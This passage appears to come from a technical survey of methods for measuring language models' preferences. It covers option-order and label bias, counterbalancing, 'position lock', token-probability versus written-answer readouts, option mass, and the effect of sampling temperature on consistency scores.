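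Opus chose fairness 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, while a model that picks at random would choose it about half the time in each. Averaging the two orders gives about 50% in both cases, but a researcher who keeps the orders separate can still see the difference.

Position effects can also cancel out in an average and still change the model's responses to single items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) scored a social-bias test with the answer options in three rotations. Using only one rotation would have misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of items the model switched between answering and abstaining purely because the options had moved. One rotation may therefore be enough to estimate the average, but a consistency score depends on how often single items switch.

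Position effects don't cancel in some comparisons. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines whether models favour their own text. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position, against 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. This pulled its own descriptions' share of wins towards one half, from 0.83 to 0.63, so the model appeared to favour its own text 19.5 points less than text by other models. Among items that it decided the same way in both orders, it favoured its own text 1.9 points more.

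### Does a fixed letter express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues defend counterbalancing in Appendix G of *Utility Engineering*. They argue that always picking "A" or always picking "B" is a way models have learned to express indifference when the prompt allows no neutral answer. On this view, researchers should record the 50-50 score that results from averaging over both orders.

Their most persuasive evidence is a single example in which GPT-4o chose between receiving a sum of money and receiving a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, but at the intermediate sum of $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. The model must have been reading the options, since changing the sum changed its choice. On other pairs where models had low confidence, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

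Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern with financial assets described by expected return and risk. Moving an asset on the menu could change the value a model gave it, but the models still rejected assets that were plainly worse than the alternative. The change in value affected their choices only when they were close to indifferent.

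These results show that position matters most when a preference is weak. They don't show that GPT-4o expresses indifference by sticking to one letter, because a constant bias towards that letter would produce the same pattern. A slight bias towards "A" would decide close choices but be outweighed by a large difference in value. If GPT-4o is expressing indifference, 50-50 is the right score for $3,000 against a car, but if it is biased, it may slightly prefer the car, and the averaging will have hidden that preference.

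#### What the better fit can show

As more general evidence, Mazeika and colleagues report that averaging the two orders makes utility models markedly better at predicting held-out choices. They call this strong evidence for the indifference reading, but the improvement would appear under either reading.

Suppose a language model answers "A" for a pair of outcomes regardless of their order. A researcher who uses one randomly chosen order records a 100% preference for whichever outcome came first, while one who averages both orders records 50%. The table gives the expected squared error of the fitted utility model in two invented cases. In the first, the language model is indifferent, so its other choices imply a probability of 0.50. In the second, its other choices imply a clear preference, with a probability of 0.95, but it failed to engage with this pair.

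| Why the model answered "A" twice | Probability implied by other choices | Error with one order | Error with both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is indifferent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| It didn't engage with the options | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Averaging reduces the error by 0.25 in both cases because it removes the same arbitrary label, and only the remaining error differs. Appendix G compares averaging with not averaging, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

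Held-out accuracy after averaging over both orders depends on how ties are scored. Suppose a model decides 70 of 100 pairs by content and the other 30 by letter. If each pair is shown in a single random order, perfect utilities would predict about 85 of the choices, which are the 70 decided by content and half of the other 30. After averaging, the 30 pairs are exact ties. Accuracy rises to 100% if ties are dropped and stays at about 85% if a coin flip settles them. Mazeika and colleagues don't specify in Appendix G how they treat ties, so some of the gain may come from the scoring.

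A more direct test would fit the utilities without the locked pairs and then compare the utilities of the two outcomes in each locked pair. If the model gives a fixed letter because it is indifferent, the two utilities should be nearly equal. If it does so because it fails to engage, many locked pairs should contain one outcome that the model clearly ranks higher elsewhere. Each outcome in *Utility Engineering* appears in about 36 comparisons on average, so there should be enough data. The test would need randomly chosen pairs, because the adaptive method picks outcomes with similar utilities. Another check would be to offer a neutral option on the locked pairs.

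### Position lock under three access conditions

Won and colleagues make the opposing case, without discussing *Utility Engineering*. They argue that a score near 0.50 can't be interpreted until the researcher has ruled out position lock. They gave 18 workplace and value dilemmas, written in Korean, to nine models from five companies. Each model answered each dilemma with a single letter 40 times, 20 times for each order of the options.

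Their extremity index measures decisiveness. If P is the counterbalanced share of draws in which a model picks a given side of a dilemma, then

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|.

The index is 1 if the model always picks the same side of each dilemma and 0 if every dilemma splits evenly. A dilemma counts as locked if the majority answer is the same letter in both orders.

The three models with the lowest index also had the most locked dilemmas. To find out whether this was due to the models or to how they were accessed, the researchers retested them under other conditions. They had first used Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. They then sent the questions directly to Anthropic's programming interface (API), and then again with reasoning enabled. Each cell below gives the index, followed by the number of locked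 dilemmas out of 18.

| Model | First client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 / 11 | 0.66 / 7 | 0.64 / 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 / 9 | 0.79 / 5 | 0.67 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 / 1 | 0.85 / 2 | 0.76 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 / 18 | no valid answers | 0.63 / 4 |

For Opus, the locked share fell from 0.61 to 0.39 after the change of client, and then to 0.22 after reasoning was enabled. The index nearly doubled at the first step and then stayed about the same. Reasoning was off both before and after the change of client, so that change must account for the rise in the index. The second fall in the locked share may have little to do with reasoning, since Opus reasoned on only 127 of its 720 prompts in that condition.

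It is unclear which part of Anthropic's client caused the lock. Won and colleagues added generic agent instructions to the direct prompts. This shifted Opus's choice probabilities by 0.17 on average and eliminated refusals, which had made up 85 of 720 replies. But the resulting choices were no closer to those from Anthropic's client. The instructions a client adds can therefore change both the model's choices and its willingness to choose, but this experiment doesn't reproduce the effect in the table.

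The DeepSeek result is hard to reconcile with the indifference interpretation. If sticking to one letter always indicated indifference, DeepSeek would have been indifferent on all 18 dilemmas through one client and on at most four with reasoning enabled. A simpler explanation is that it failed to engage with the question. GPT-4o may still have been indifferent between $3,000 and a car, because the same behaviour can have different causes in different models or on different items.

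#### The correlation of −0.986

Across the nine models, the index and the share of locked dilemmas have a correlation of −0.986. Won and colleagues point out that this correlation largely follows from how the index is calculated, so it is weaker evidence that lock explains low scores than its size suggests. A locked dilemma has a counterbalanced share near 0.5 and contributes almost nothing to the index. A model locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas can therefore score no higher than about 7/18, or 0.39, however firm its other choices are.

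Eight of the nine models scored between 82% and 100% of this ceiling, so their points lay close to a downward-sloping line and the correlation had to be near −1. The correlation reflects how the two measures are constructed, and would be similar for almost any set of models that choose firmly when they aren't locked.

Averaging the locked and unlocked dilemmas separately is more informative. Opus had an average index of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven, while Sonnet averaged 0.09 on its nine locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the other nine. Sonnet's overall score of 0.48 therefore combines very firm choices with almost even splits and isn't typical of either group. However, the unlocked dilemmas are a selected group, so their average doesn't estimate what the model would have done on the locked ones.

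#### Locks that arise by chance

A model that picks "A" or "B" at random with equal probability has a 41.2% chance of giving a majority for "A" in 20 draws in one order, the same chance for "B", and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The chance of the same majority in both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so on average about six of the 18 dilemmas would count as locked by chance.

DeepSeek's 18 locks are far above this. Opus's 11 are more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.017), although that figure doesn't correct for the number of models tested. Sonnet's nine are compatible with coin flipping (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues treat its case as undetermined. The floor of 0.339 applies only to a model that is indifferent on every dilemma. A model with firm views on half of them would have about three locks by chance, so a count below six doesn't rule out locks that aren't due to chance.

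Counting majorities also discards information. A letter that wins 11 to 9 in both orders counts as a lock, and so does Opus's result on the fairness dilemma, where it chose the same letter 20 out of 20 times in each order. If Opus had chosen between the two letters at random, the chance of it choosing the same one all 40 times would be less than one in 500 billion. The researchers suggest improving the method with a test on each dilemma's letter counts, which would distinguish these cases.

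A model that flipped a coin for each answer would have an average index of about 0.13, because chance keeps the index above its minimum, as it does with average confidence. A model that answers "B" 95% of the time regardless of content, as DeepSeek did, would average about 0.05. DeepSeek scored 0.06, which is lower than coin flipping would normally give. This rules out random choice as an explanation, but DeepSeek could still be indifferent between the options and default to a fixed letter.

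#### What 18 dilemmas can support

Each dilemma accounts for 5.6 percentage points of the locked share, so the last step for Opus, from 0.39 to 0.22, is a difference of three dilemmas. Sonnet 5 had three locked dilemmas in one run with reasoning enabled and four in another with a smaller limit on output. The set is too small to rank models that differ by one or two locked dilemmas, though it can support a claim about a change from 18 to four.

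The results may also depend on language. Claude Opus 5, a later model, had three locked dilemmas in Korean with reasoning at maximum effort. In English it never had more than one at any effort setting, including two at which it didn't reason. The reasoning settings also differed between the two experiments, so language may not be the only cause.

One apparent lock was a parsing error. Haiku often declined one of the dilemmas with a sentence such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The original program accepted any "A" or "B" anywhere in a reply, so it counted these refusals as choices and the dilemma looked locked. A stricter rule, which accepts only replies that begin with "A" or "B", excluded 26 of the 40 draws, and the dilemma no longer looked locked.

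### Separating words, positions and verdicts

Swapping two options labelled A and B changes both the label and the position of each option, because A is always printed first. Researchers disagree about which matters more. *GYROval* cites a study that traced most of the bias to the label, while other work attributes it to position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the two by varying the labels and the printed order independently.

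Huang tested ten models in 23 configurations, mostly different reasoning settings, with 1.35 million requests about 20 moral dilemmas. Huang started from a bias that Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025. Models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action as when asked whether they oppose it, although a consistent model would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

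In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes" also has a position on the page, and it affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang first separates word from position by printing the instruction as either "yes or no" or "no or yes". For each printed order, he measures how much more often a model endorses an action when "yes" endorses it than when "no" does. If the results are d₁ with "yes" first and d₂ with "no" first, then

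word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias. With "yes" listed first, it endorsed actions 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant endorsement than when "no" did. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which together imply a d₂ of −0.49. The model tended to choose "no" and whichever word came last. These figures come from the 43% of complete question sets in which the program could read every answer.

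To isolate the effect of the verdict, Huang used neutral labels such as A and B to stand for "yes" and "no". The prompts covered every combination of question, label and printed order. Any remaining tendency to affirm the question, whether it asks about approving or opposing, is then due to the verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an almost undetectable word effect of −0.03 but a verdict effect of +0.42, so a test that only reversed yes-or-no questions would have found little wrong with it.

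The size of this verdict effect depends on how the question is reversed. Huang's main experiment replaced "approve" with "oppose". When he rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action, Luna's verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while its word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore depends on both Luna and the way the question was reversed, and doesn't establish a general tendency to say yes.

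Models differ in whether an option's label or its position biases them more. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.32 towards the label "B" and only 0.09 towards the first position. When the labels were 1 and 2, its label effect was 0.01. Claude Sonnet 5, also without reasoning, had a pull of 0.22 towards the last position and 0.07 towards "B". Changing the labels would remove most of Claude Opus 5's bias but little of Claude Sonnet 5's.

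### The size of a bias and the decisiveness of a model

An average bias also depends on how many of the questions are close calls for the model. Huang separates this from the strength of the bias with a two-parameter formula. He first estimates the model's leaning θ on each dilemma from ratings of how acceptable each action is, on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability that the model picks a given action is then

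p = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is again the logistic function. The sign is plus when the word or position favours that action and minus when it favours the other. The susceptibility m is the strength of the pull, in the same units as θ. The parameter s determines how gradually the probabilities change with θ, so a small s means a decisive model.

The table compares two invented models with the same susceptibility, m = 0.2. Each pair of probabilities shows how often the model picks an action when the pull is towards that action and when it is away from it.

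| Leaning θ | Decisive model (s = 0.05) | Gap | Hesitant model (s = 0.4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 and 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 and 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 and 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.78 and 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 and 0.73 | 0.15 |

Suppose a test has one dilemma with a leaning of 0 and nine with a leaning of 0.6. The decisive model has an average gap of 0.10 and the hesitant one 0.16, so the decisive model looks less biased. If all ten dilemmas had a leaning of 0, the averages would be 0.96 and 0.24, and the decisive model would look four times as biased, even though both models have the same susceptibility in both tests.

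The second row also shows that a counterbalanced average can understate a weak preference. The decisive model would choose its preferred action 88% of the time without any pull, but with the pull it averages 56% over the two orders. Averaging prevents the bias from favouring either option, but it doesn't recover the preference the model would otherwise have expressed.

In Huang's data, a near-zero average had three different explanations. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to indifferent on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word effect (m = −0.03), so it was robust to the wording. Gemini 3 Flash was close to indifferent on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that it had sizeable pulls in opposite directions that the test mostly missed. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data barely constrained its susceptibility.

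The formula has been tested on new material once. Huang fitted it to Claude Haiku 4.5 and used it to predict the model's average biases on ten new dilemmas before reading the answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32, but reusing the old average would have been more accurate. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The formula is useful for explaining how averages can mislead, but less reliable for describing individual answers.

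### Do order effects shrink with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues base their claim that order effects become rare in larger models on preliminary observations and the rise in average confidence. But confidence would also rise if models developed stronger preferences while their bias towards a particular option letter stayed the same. In many random pairs from their list of outcomes, one outcome is clearly preferred, so the bias would seldom change the choice of a model with strong preferences. Order effects could therefore become rare on this list but remain just as strong when a model is nearly indifferent between two outcomes.

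The count of locked pairs is somewhat more robust. In Huang's formula, position determines the majority answer whenever the leaning is smaller than the pull, whatever the value of s. In the table, both models are locked in the first two rows and neither is in the last two. With enough draws, decisiveness alone therefore can't lower the count. A wider spread of leanings still can, because it leaves fewer pairs whose leaning is smaller than the pull.

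Results from recent models offer little support for a steady decline in bias as models get larger. In Won and colleagues' study, Opus had more locked dilemmas than Haiku, the smaller model, under all three access conditions. Huang reports that the biases in his sample don't consistently rise or fall with scale or release date, and that all 23 configurations had at least one bias whose interval excluded zero. Neither study properly tests the effect of size, because the companies don't publish their models' sizes and the samples are small. A decline from very small models to medium ones is still plausible, because Moore and colleagues found order bias in most of their models below 34 billion parameters.

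A better test would estimate m for several sizes of one model family, using pairs of options between which each model is nearly indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues' adaptive sampling already selects more of these pairs, and they present each pair in both orders. They could add a position term to the Thurstonian model and fit the two orders separately, using the responses they already have.

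## Comparisons of token probabilities, short answers and long answers

The size of an order effect can also depend on the readout. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, groups readouts into three families. The example is again the city's choice between planting trees (A) and repairing its library (B).

- To use token probabilities, the researcher looks up how likely "A" and "B" are as the next token, before the model has written anything, and rescales the two probabilities to sum to one.
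- To use a short answer, the researcher tells the model to reply with one letter, lets it write a few tokens, and has a program extract the letter. Some researchers also restrict the vocabulary, so that the model can only write a listed option.
- To use a long answer, the researcher lets the model reply freely, then has a classifier, often another language model, decide which option the text supports.

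These readouts can give different results for the same model and prompt. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.03 to "A" as the next token, 0.01 to "B", and 0.96 to "I", the start of "I cannot choose between these". Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to 1 gives a 75% preference (0.03/0.04) for "A", the trees. But greedy decoding produces a refusal, and sampling at a temperature of 1 produces one in about 96 of 100 replies.

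Reading the text doesn't solve the problem if the researcher drops the 96 refusals, because three of the other four replies favour the trees, which is 75% again. Restricting the vocabulary has the same effect as dropping the refusals, but it also makes every reply look valid. With unrestricted text, the researcher can at least see the refusals and decide how to count them.

The first token can also be misleading when the model does choose. If half of the replies that start with "I" continue with "would choose B", the model picks the library with probability 0.49 and the trees with probability 0.03. The library then accounts for 94% of the replies that pick an option, but the trees still have the higher rescaled token probability.

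Scherrer and colleagues define a quantity that covers all these wordings. They call it the action likelihood:

p(a | x) = sum of p(s | x) over all token sequences s that express a choice of action a in scenario x.

"A", "Option A" and "I would plant the trees" all count as the same action. Counts of sampled replies estimate the total probability of all phrasings of that action. The paper's entropy measure is also calculated over actions, so a model that makes the same choice in ten different phrasings has an entropy of zero.

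Question-form consistency (QF-C) depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose a model gives the trees a probability of 0.03 and the library 0.01, and swapping the options reverses these probabilities. After rescaling to exclude refusals, the preference for the trees falls from 75% to 25%, and QF-C over the two forms is 0.81. If refusal counts as a third outcome, QF-C is 0.99, because the model refuses 96% of the time in both forms.

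### When little probability lies on the options

Rescaling magnifies small changes in probability. In the example, moving two percentage points from "A" to "B" changes the preference for "A" from 75% to 25%. If the two letters had shared all the probability, the same move would have changed it from 75% to 73%.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines option mass as the total probability on the first tokens of the permitted answers. The paper's prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer that question correctly after seeing only a short note, and allowed the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The median option mass was below 0.5 on all nine models and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on Qwen3 4B.

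The models were often about to answer the quoted question instead of giving a forecast. On three Qwen3 models, the most likely next token was an answer letter for at least 95% of the items. The scoring program still produced a forecast for every item, but on average across these models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong.

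The researchers then supplied the opening words of the model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised the median option mass above 0.5 on all nine models. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the probability that a forecast ranked a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one rose from 49% to 62%. The forecasts were still poor, with a squared error slightly larger than that of a constant 50% forecast.

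A score can still be useful when option mass is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet the rescaled preference between them ranked correct answers above wrong ones 86% of the time. Low option mass is a reason to check a score against other evidence.

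Formatting problems can also make token probabilities misleading. Two models tended to put a space before the answer, so whitespace was often their most likely next token. In Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token couldn't distinguish between them. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the option mass, the most likely next token, what the model writes when it continues freely, and whether the options start with different tokens.

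The wording of a prompt affects how much probability a model puts on the answers. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, had models complete phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is". When the prompt did not end in "morally", Llama 3.2 1B put only 2% to 16% of its probability on evaluative words such as "good" or "wrong". Adding two opening sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other a flat tyre bad, raised this to between 31% and 63%.

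Liga and colleagues score a phrase by subtracting the total probability of 14 negative words from that of 14 positive ones, without rescaling. The score therefore grows with the option mass, which is the total probability of all 28 words. If positive words have 80% of the option mass, the score is 0.06 at an option mass of 10% and 0.30 at 50%, though the balance between positive and negative is the same. A model could look more decisive only because the opening sentences prompted it to use evaluative words. For some prompts where these words have little probability, the researchers instead use the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals, which avoids this problem.

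### First tokens and written answers in 2024

Two studies from 2024 showed that first-token probabilities can differ greatly from what a chat model writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models 414 survey questions about public issues. They checked whether the option with the highest first-token probability matched the one the model chose in its reply. Their classifier identified the written choice with 99% accuracy, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

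The model's most likely letter and its written answer disagreed on 66.2% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable number involved no refusal. Stricter instructions to start with a letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models. Showing the model an example that ended in "Answer: C" was usually less helpful. In the largest Llama 2 model, the example made "C" the most likely letter about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

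The researchers also showed each question with the options in ten different orders and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. The table gives the results for the three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters).

| Instruction | First token, 7B / 13B / 70B | Written answer, 7B / 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Select one option | 1.19 / 1.14 / 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.43 |
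| Give only a single letter | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.49 / 0.51 |
| Start with a single letter | 0.85 / 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.44 / 0.52 |
| Follow an example of the format | 1.33 / 1.32 / 1.25 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.71 |

Under the first instruction, consistency measured from the first token rises with model size, while consistency measured from the text stays flat. Under the second, the largest model is the most consistent by its first token and the least consistent by its written answers. Including an example almost removes the first-token trend.

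Because refusals count as answers here, the flat text results may hide an effect of model size. The smallest model refused about half of the questions, and the largest refused fewer than a tenth. If the smallest model refused the same questions in every order, those questions had an entropy of zero, and an overall average of 0.41 would mean about 0.8 on the questions it answered. The corresponding figure for the largest model would be below 0.5. Larger models may therefore have been more consistent when they answered.

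The follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), repeated the comparison on MMLU with four models. Entropy again measured how often reordering the options changed the answer.

| Model | Mismatch between readouts | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
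| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were more stable than first-token answers in the three models with a large mismatch between the two, and equally stable in Mistral, which usually began its reply with the answer letter as instructed. Gemma often began with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so the researchers read a later token for these models, but this helped only slightly. In the two models with a mismatch above 50%, written answers were also less biased towards particular letters than first-token answers that had been statistically corrected for that bias.

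Llama 2 7B's written answers in the moral scenarios category showed zero bias towards any answer letter only because the model refused all 895 questions and never chose a letter.

### Newer models and reasoning

Those studies used old models, but the readout still matters in newer ones. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, and also ran the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on. The models predicted how a person with a given description would vote or answer an opinion question. Each question came in four formats, with the options written out or labelled, and in the original or reversed order.

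The table shows how well the predictions agreed across the four formats, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Readout | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, vocabulary restricted to the options | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Short answer in a fixed format | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
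| Written reasoning, then a short answer | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Long answer, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

This is nearly the opposite of the Llama 2 result. Agreement rises steeply with model size when measured from the text, but not when measured from unrestricted first-token probabilities. One possible reason is that the models were predicting other people's opinions, so refusals may have played a smaller part. The two studies also used different measures of consistency. Whatever the reason, token probabilities don't always exaggerate a scaling trend, nor does text always remove one.

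Part of the trend in the text readouts may come from the procedure. Each model classified its own long answers, so a small model could express the same view in all four formats and then misclassify some of them. Using the same stronger classifier for every model would separate real inconsistency from misclassification. Ahnert and colleagues also excluded results with more than 10% invalid answers, so the rows may not cover the same sets of models and questions.

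Reasoning didn't remove the differences between readouts. For models in reasoning mode, the researchers read the first token after the reasoning ended, but the token-probability methods still tended to produce invalid answers, especially with these models. Reasoning also didn't consistently bring the predictions closer to people's real answers.

A model's written answers can differ from results based on its token probabilities, even when the valid options hold most of the probability. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares the ratings models write for general claims with the average of the valid ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Nearly all the probability fell on valid ratings, and the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and question. Qwen3 8B wrote its most probable rating on 95% to 99% of items, but OLMo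 did so on as few as 58%.

A model's short answer can differ from its most probable rating when the model writes a number in several tokens. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives the rating 100 a probability of 0.35, 75 a probability of 0.25 and 70 a probability of 0.20. The first digit is "7" with probability 0.45 and "1" with probability 0.35, so greedy decoding starts with "7" and produces 75, although 100 is more probable.

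### Short choices and long arguments

People who ask a model for advice usually get a long answer, so it matters whether short answers predict the values expressed in long ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this on base and aligned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The aligned versions had been trained further on instructions or human preferences.

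For short answers, the researchers used DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each action stands for several values. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it stands for values such as honesty and courage, while keeping quiet stands for privacy and independence. The researchers turned the choices into a score for each of 301 values with TrueSkill, a method that infers the skill of individual video game players from team results.

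For long answers, the researchers asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected its most preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared. They also collected long answers to 63 survey questions from the OpinionQA dataset.

The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Alignment training improved the correlation modestly overall, but it remained low in Mistral and OLMo. Long answers of different lengths also gave different scores. Value scores from five arguments matched those from ten or 20 less closely than the scores from ten and 20 matched each other. Alignment training improved agreement between lengths on the everyday dilemmas but not consistently on the survey questions. The study tested no models above 10 billion parameters, so it cannot show an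 effect of model size.

Noise can weaken the correlation between short-answer and long-answer scores even when a model expresses the same values in both formats. For example, if the underlying preferences are identical but the short-answer scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the long-answer scores 0.5, the expected correlation is √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. Nair and Wang suggest that noise may explain OLMo's low correlation, because its long answers varied a lot between samples.

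Scoring long answers can also make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. If a model lists ten arguments in random order, a value that fits five of them first appears at position 1.8 on average, and a value that fits only one at position 5.5. A broad value such as respect would therefore tend to score higher than a narrow one even if the order meant nothing. The improvement after alignment is also ambiguous, because an aligned model may just be better at following the instruction to put its preferred arguments first.

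### Risks for comparisons of model size

Measuring base models by token probabilities and chat models by greedily decoded text can create a false scaling trend. Suppose a small base model and a large chat model both favour the same option with probability 0.7. The base model will appear 70% confident and the chat model 100%. If the larger models in a sample are more often chat models, confidence will appear to rise with size even though the preferences are the same.

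Using token probabilities for both doesn't fully solve this. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on maths problems, the base version of Gemma 4 31B spread its probability fairly widely over possible first tokens, while the instruction-tuned version put nearly all of it on one. Forcing the tuned version to start with a different token barely changed how often it reached the right answer, so the high probability of its usual first token was poor evidence of how much that token mattered. These were not value questions, but the result shows why a sharper first-token distribution need not mean a firmer judgement.

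Further training can also change how well a model's answers reflect information it already represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using linear probes to measure what information their internal states contained. The probes were at or near their maximum accuracy in every model when classifying statements with and without negation as true or false, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Post-training made answers worse on average when models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, although the probes separated the two kinds of text well. Because post-training improves answers to some questions and worsens answers to others, no single correction can make base and chat models comparable.

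Some scoring methods underestimate what certain models can do. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on web pages that individual people had visited. This training doesn't teach a model to follow instructions. On a small control test with four options per question, reading the option letters gave accuracy at the chance level of 25%, while scoring the probability of each option's full text gave 70% to 72%.

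The results of full-text scoring can depend on how the scores are adjusted. In the main experiment, when Wigbels and colleagues adjusted only for the length of the options, the trained models matched participants' answers 5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This improvement disappeared when they also corrected for phrases that are likely in any context.

A comparison can go wrong even if all the models are chat models, because smaller ones may follow the answer format less often. Suppose a small and a large model both keep their choice 90% of the time after the options swap places, as long as they answer in the requested format. When they don't, their letter probabilities are arbitrary and agree only 50% of the time. If the small model follows the format on 60% of items and the large one on 95%, letter probabilities will show 74% consistency for the small model and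 88% for the large one, although the two are equally consistent when they follow the format.

| Treatment of items where the model doesn't follow the format | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the letter probabilities anyway | 74% | 88% |
| Drop these items | 90% | 90% |
| Count them as inconsistent | 54% | 86% |

The 14-point gap in the first row comes entirely from answers that don't follow the required format. Dropping those items closes the gap in this example but, as with refusals, would make a model look better than it is if its format failures were mainly on difficult questions.

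Researchers have to measure the size of this problem for each set of models and prompts. In the forecasting experiment by Guo and colleagues, the median option mass rose across the four Qwen3 models, from about 10⁻¹⁵ at 4 billion parameters to 0.004 at 32 billion. But SmolLM2, with only 1.7 billion parameters, had a median of 0.39, the highest of the nine models, so Guo and colleagues claim no size trend across families.

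A safer comparison would give every model the same prompts, use both a token-probability and a text readout for each, and report option mass and refusal rate by model size. If consistency rises with size in only one readout, the trend may come from how the models answer rather than from their preferences. A rise in both would be stronger evidence of a trend in preferences, though refusals and the classifier could still affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions are a partial check of this kind.

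## Repeated-sampling experiments on temperature and greedy decoding

Two researchers who give a model the same prompt and read its written answer can still report different consistency scores, because they may sample at different temperatures. Temperature acts only on the last step, when the program turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token. In the standard formula, which Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, state in full, the program divides every logit by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities. If "A" and "B" are the only possible tokens, the result depends on the gap d between their logits:

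p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)),

where p is the probability of the letter with the higher logit. Two independent draws agree if both give that letter or both give the other one, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

With a logit gap of 1, the likelier letter's probability p is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and two draws agree 61% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, p rises to 0.88 and agreement to 79%. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the likelier letter, so agreement is 100%, although the model computes the same logits in all three cases.

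The formula depends on d and T only through the ratio d/T. We therefore cannot use replies alone to distinguish a model with a gap of 1 at a temperature of 0.5 from a model with a gap of 2 at a temperature of 1.

Majority voting raises agreement in a similar way. If a researcher asks the question n times (n being odd) and records the more common answer, the chance that the vote goes to the likelier letter is

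Pₙ = sum over k > n/2 of C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and two separate votes agree with probability Pₙ² + (1 − Pₙ)². With a gap of 1, agreement is 61% for single replies, 71% for votes of three and 78% for votes of five, so five replies at a temperature of 1 do about as much as halving the temperature.

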